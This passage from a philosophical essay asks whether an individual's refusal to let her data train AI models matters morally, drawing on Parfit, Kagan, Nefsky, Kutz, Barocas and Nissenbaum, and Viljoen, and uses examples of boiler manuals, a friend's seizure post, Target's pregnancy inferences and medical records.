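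This would keep the members' conversations out of the companion, but the company could still build one from other people's conversations, or from novels and film scripts. To prevent that, the association would need the company to promise not to build AI companions at all. A developer has little reason to promise this unless it badly needs the group's data or a law gives the group a say over the product. Novelists who controlled most recent fiction might get one developer to agree not to sell a tool for writing novels, but they would then need the same promise from every other developer.

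## Moral arguments about a refusal that changes nothing

Most contributors do not belong to an association that could bargain for them, so they decide alone about data that a developer could easily do without. A and B, who posted the same boiler manual, are in this position. If A refuses and B does not, the model still scores 12 out of 12. It is then hard to say what wrong the developer does by using A's copy against her will. It is also hard to say why A should bother to refuse, even if she thinks that models that can repair boilers will put heating engineers out of work.

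### Harm that nobody causes alone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each torturer used to turn a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. The victim could not notice the effect of any single turn, but a thousand turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

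Parfit thinks that each torturer still acts just as wrongly. He believes that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so that each torturer adds a little to a thousand people's pain. But he prefers to argue that each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. Many people would reject the first argument. They think a torturer who came to work alone, and gave one unnoticeable turn to victims already in pain from natural causes, would do nothing wrong.

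If the boiler model does serious harm, A may be in a similar group. Parfit defines the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For questions that need only the manual, that group is A and B. Read literally, though, the definition makes C alone responsible for questions that need both the manual and her glossary, because she could have prevented the model's ability to answer them by herself, and this seems too lenient toward A and B.

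A refusal meant to do good is harder to defend in this way. Parfit imagines a thousand people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, but Parfit thinks everyone ought to pour, provided they believe enough others will. A novelist who hopes to keep models from writing novels can hardly believe enough others will refuse when so few people opt out.

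### A small chance of tipping the balance

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that many of these cases contain a hidden threshold. A butcher may not notice each chicken he sells, but when he has sold 25 he orders 25 more. A customer has only a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, but the order is for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken. If $n$ people's acts together do good worth $g$ and harm worth $B$, the expected value of each act is

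$$\frac{g - B}{n}$$

which is negative whenever the harm is greater than the good.

Suppose a model gains an ability that does $1 million of harm once enough people contribute data. The number of contributors is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000, and the number needed is one unknown value in that range. One withdrawal matters only if the two numbers are equal, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,000. Withdrawing therefore prevents an expected $1,000 of harm. If opting out takes a contributor ten minutes, she has a good reason to do it.

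Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that we usually know more than this. He describes a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A threshold exists, but each customer's chance of crossing it is far below 1 in 5,000. The unsold shirts act as a buffer, and Budolfson argues that real supply chains have buffers at every stage.

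The same can happen with data. In the last two rows below, past experience suggests that about 750 people will contribute (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50).

| What is known | Chance that one withdrawal matters | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| About 750 contributors, threshold at 750 | 1 in 125 | $8,000 |
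| About 750 contributors, threshold at 500 | 3 in 100 million | 3 cents |

Knowing more can therefore make a refusal matter either more or less than the average. Higher stakes can also make up for a small chance. Parfit points out that nuclear engineers should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, and if the ability did $1 trillion of harm, the withdrawal in the last row would prevent an expected $30,000. But a wider buffer soon outweighs any realistic stakes. With the threshold at 250, the chance falls to about 1.5 in a trillion trillion. (Bell curves tend to understate how often predictions go badly wrong, so the true chance is probably higher, though still tiny.)

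Alastair Norcross, who has made much the same argument as Kagan, maintains that such objections fail even against the specific calculations he and Kagan gave. For training data, the strength of Kagan's argument seems to depend on how scarce the material is. Olmo 3's developers used about one web document in eighty, so plenty of other pages could replace one that somebody withdraws. The argument is much stronger for a painter who has only just enough pictures online for a model to imitate her.

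### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a Hillary Clinton supporter who thinks of her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory, but doesn't think it will make a difference. Nefsky thinks the voter is getting something right. In Nefsky's view, an act can help bring about an outcome even if it doesn't alone decide whether the outcome happens.

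How much reason people have to contribute depends partly on whether the outcome is still open. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), Nefsky adds to the water cart example a machine that will fill the cart whatever anyone does. People then have much less reason to give up their water, although one pint makes no noticeable difference in either case. An account of our reasons should explain this, and she argues that it can't if it abandons the idea that one person's act can help bring about the outcome.

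By this test, a refusal that arrives after training is too late to help prevent that model's abilities, but it may still help with the next model. A's refusal can help if B might also withdraw, but not if B's copy is certain to stay. Fanciullo objects to Nefsky's account in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, and the question in his title is fair, because if the next model will turn out the same whether or not A helps, it is not obvious why she should care about helping.

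### Taking part in someone else's project

A person may not want to be part of the project. The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that someone takes part in a joint project if she acts with the intention of doing her part in it, and that she then shares responsibility for what the group does, even if her own act makes no difference.

This applies to an author who signs a licence so that a developer can train on her books, and to the developer's engineers. It doesn't obviously apply to A, who posted a manual to help people with broken boilers and may never have heard of the model. Kutz's account therefore gives A a reason to turn down a licence, but perhaps not a reason to look for an opt-out form.

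Nefsky also objects that if A's manual is useless to the project because B's copy is there, it is unclear why supplying it counts as doing her part. Kutz sometimes suggests that an act can count because of what it expresses. But A could express her opposition just as well by writing a letter to a newspaper and leaving her manual where it is, so this suggestion gives her no particular reason to withhold the manual.

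Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren tried to avoid these problems by dropping the intention. On their view, anyone who adds to the quantity that does the harm takes part in it, which would include A. In Nefsky's counterexample, a vending machine sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. Two people put in five and ten dollars to feed some starving hikers, enough for three bars. A third person has only a quarter, which is not enough to get another bar. Adding it would make her a participant on this view, but she has no moral reason to add it. Similarly, if all that matters is whether a writer takes part, withholding 99 of her 100 posts would not keep her out of the project.

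Still, many people feel that they should keep out of some projects even when refusing won't prevent the harm. In an example by Bernard Williams, a chemist is offered a job in weapons research that someone else will take if he refuses. Nefsky treats this as a separate problem, about why we should not be among the causes of a harm that will happen anyway. She thinks there is some reason not to be the last of Parfit's torturers. Such a reason may best explain why A might refuse when she knows that it won't change the model, but it applies only if she thinks the model is seriously wrong, not just a bit annoying.

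### Using someone's data without harming her

The arguments so far concern what A should do. The developer's conduct is a separate issue, because people can wrong each other without doing any damage. If a man borrows his neighbour's bicycle without asking while she is away and returns it undamaged, she is no worse off, but the decision was hers to make. Budolfson, who is sceptical about expected effects, accepts that joining a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the outcome would be the same without the extra attacker.

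If A has this kind of authority over her manual, the developer wrongs her by training on it after she has refused, regardless of how the model scores. But it is hard to show that she has it. A plumber who reads the manual and repairs boilers for a living doesn't need her permission. Defenders of consent have to explain why training is more like borrowing the bicycle than like reading the manual. They could point to the scale of the copying, or argue that the model may compete with the people whose work it learned from. Those are reasons to give authors a say over training, but they are partly about its effects, so the argument from authority partly depends on consequences.

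A might also complain that the developer is using her data for a purpose she rejects. This complaint seems weak for a boiler manual but strong for a recording of someone's voice or an account of their time in a psychiatric hospital. It can hold even if the developer didn't need her data. If the developer trains on both copies of the manual, both contribute to the training, although either would have been enough. If it removes duplicates and keeps B's copy, it hasn't trained on A's.

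A developer has a weak argument if it replies that A's refusal makes no difference. If the model is just as good without her manual, the developer loses almost nothing by leaving it out, so it has very little reason to override her. The developer has a better case when a million people refuse, since honouring all their refusals might make the model noticeably worse. But it then has to justify overriding a million people, and it can't do that by pointing out that each person's data makes little difference.

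### A fact that a friend posted

The arguments are less useful to someone who did not supply the data. Suppose Tom writes on a public forum that his friend Maya has epilepsy and describes what he did when she had a seizure. Another friend has posted elsewhere that Maya has epilepsy, so a model could learn this without Tom's post.

Maya can't withhold anything, because she wrote neither post. If she persuades Tom to delete his, the other friend's post remains. Kagan's argument might give Tom a reason to delete his post if he thinks the other friend may do the same. It gives Maya a reason to ask them both to delete their posts. The argument from complicity doesn't apply to Maya, because she has taken part in nothing, and it has little force for Tom, because he wanted to explain first aid.

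Consent depends on who has the authority to give it. If the author does, Tom can agree to training and Maya has no say. If the person the data is about does, Maya can refuse even if Tom agrees. That protects her, but a general right to veto true statements about yourself would stop other people from telling their own stories, and the seizure is part of Tom's life too. A narrower right seems more reasonable. Maya could insist that the developer remove her name, and Tom could still let the developer use his advice.

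Her complaint about being used is also weaker once her name is removed, because the model learns about seizures and not about her. If a chatbot reveals her epilepsy to her employer, she has the much simpler complaint that it harmed her.

### When other people's consent is enough

A company might also work out Maya's condition from her shopping, even if nobody posts about her. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, give the example of the American retailer Target. Its analysts looked at what customers on its baby shower registry had bought, then searched for the same pattern in other customers' purchases to find those who were likely to be pregnant. Data from a small group who had disclosed their pregnancies thus let Target infer the pregnancies of many other customers.

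Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". A refusal protects a person less as the people who consent become a more representative sample. Such a sample can be very small. About 1,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate a simple proportion to within roughly three percentage points, whether the population is a hundred thousand or a hundred million. Predicting something about individuals usually takes data from more people, but still only a small part of a large population.

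People who consent may differ from those who refuse, which would make the company's guesses about the refusers less accurate. The guesses would not necessarily be less harmful, since the company may act on them anyway. An employer who wrongly infers that Maya is pregnant can still refuse to hire her.

Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that data law wrongly deals mainly with the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data, and largely leaves out the "horizontal" relation between that person and others who resemble her. In her example, Adam, a former gang member, posts photographs of his tattoos and labels them as gang-related to help identify other members. A company trains a tattoo recognition system on the photographs, and the authorities use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Giving Adam more control over his photographs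 would not help Ben, because Adam is happy with how the company uses them.

Economists would call the effect on Ben an externality, like pollution. Viljoen accepts this description but thinks it is incomplete. A factory owner would gladly get rid of the pollution if he could do so for free, but a data company wants to learn about people like Ben, because that is what makes Adam's data valuable. She concludes that people need a democratic say over what data an organisation collects about a population and why. She cares most about whether data use creates unequal or oppressive relations between groups, which consent can't settle.

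### When the group decides against one person

Viljoen's test case is a public water authority in a drought-prone region. The authority collects detailed records of households' water use so it can share water fairly. Some residents object because the records reveal their daily habits. One of them, Cate, gains little from withholding her records, since the authority can learn about households like hers from her neighbours. But if many people withhold theirs, the authority's plans will be less accurate, and the poorest and driest districts will suffer most. Viljoen thinks compulsory collection can be legitimate here if everyone affected has a proper say in its purposes and conditions.

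Someone who values individual control can reply that having a say doesn't mean getting one's way. Cate may lose every vote, and there would still be an official record of when she gets up at night. Viljoen's example of the tattoos shows that individual consent is not enough to protect everyone, but it doesn't show that we can do without it. An elected government can also do harm. Viljoen discusses how US immigration authorities use location data to find and detain undocumented immigrants, who have no vote. She would say that this use isn't democratic in her sense, because it treats people as unequal. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on the standard of equality to protect the minority, since the vote may not.

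Medical research offers a way to combine individual consent with review by an ethics board. As Barocas and Nissenbaum point out, the board considers a study's risks and benefits before anyone asks patients for consent. It can reject a study even if every patient would have joined, and patients can still refuse to take part in one it approves. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014) draws a similar distinction between empowering people and protecting them. European data protection law already does some of both, since companies must keep personal data secure even if people have agreed to everything.

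In Cate's case, such a system could forbid the authority from selling the records or giving them to the police, and still let her withhold her own. This would work as long as few people did the same. If so many refused that the poorer districts ran short of water, the case for compulsory collection would be much stronger.

### Duties to contribute

The water cart example is also an argument for sharing data. A patient who adds her record to a medical model may improve it too little for anyone to notice, but all the records together could help thousands of people. If the torturers aren't excused by how little each of them contributes, neither is a patient who withholds her record when sharing it would take little sacrifice.

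Parfit adds, however, that a latecomer has no reason to pour her pint into a cart that is already full, because it would only make another pint overflow. Similarly, a model may already have all the records it can use for a common illness. It may also matter how many others are joining in. Viljoen mentions COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, which health authorities aimed to have 60% of the population use, although lower numbers were also expected to help.

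Suppose researchers want to estimate how often a drug causes a side effect, and the true rate is 20%. With records from a million patients, their estimate will typically be off by about 0.04 percentage points, or about 0.06 if half of the patients refuse. That difference is unlikely to change anyone's treatment. For a rare disease with 100 patients, the typical error is 4 percentage points if they all contribute and 5.7 if half refuse. The same rate of refusal does far more damage to the small group, and each member's record matters much more.

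In *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, Lerman (2013) observes that legal debates about big data have focused on people whose data companies collect, and he draws attention to the people who are left out. A group about which there is little data may get worse predictions and worse treatment even if none of its members has refused. Its members then have more reason than most to contribute their data.

People with rare diseases, whose records may help research most, may also have more to lose by sharing them. Removing the names does little to hide someone who is one of three people in her county with a disease. A duty based only on how much each record helps would therefore fall most heavily on people who are already ill and easy to identify. It seems fairer to ask more of the researchers, such as keeping the records in a secure environment, using them only for agreed purposes and making sure the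 patients can get the treatments that result.

Even a strong duty to contribute data does not give anyone the right to take it. Many people think they ought to give blood but would still object if a hospital took it without asking. A patient who refuses to share her record for no good reason may be acting badly towards others with her disease, but that alone doesn't entitle researchers to use it. They would also have to show that her refusal harms other patients seriously enough to justify compulsion, and the harm from a single missing record is almost never that serious.
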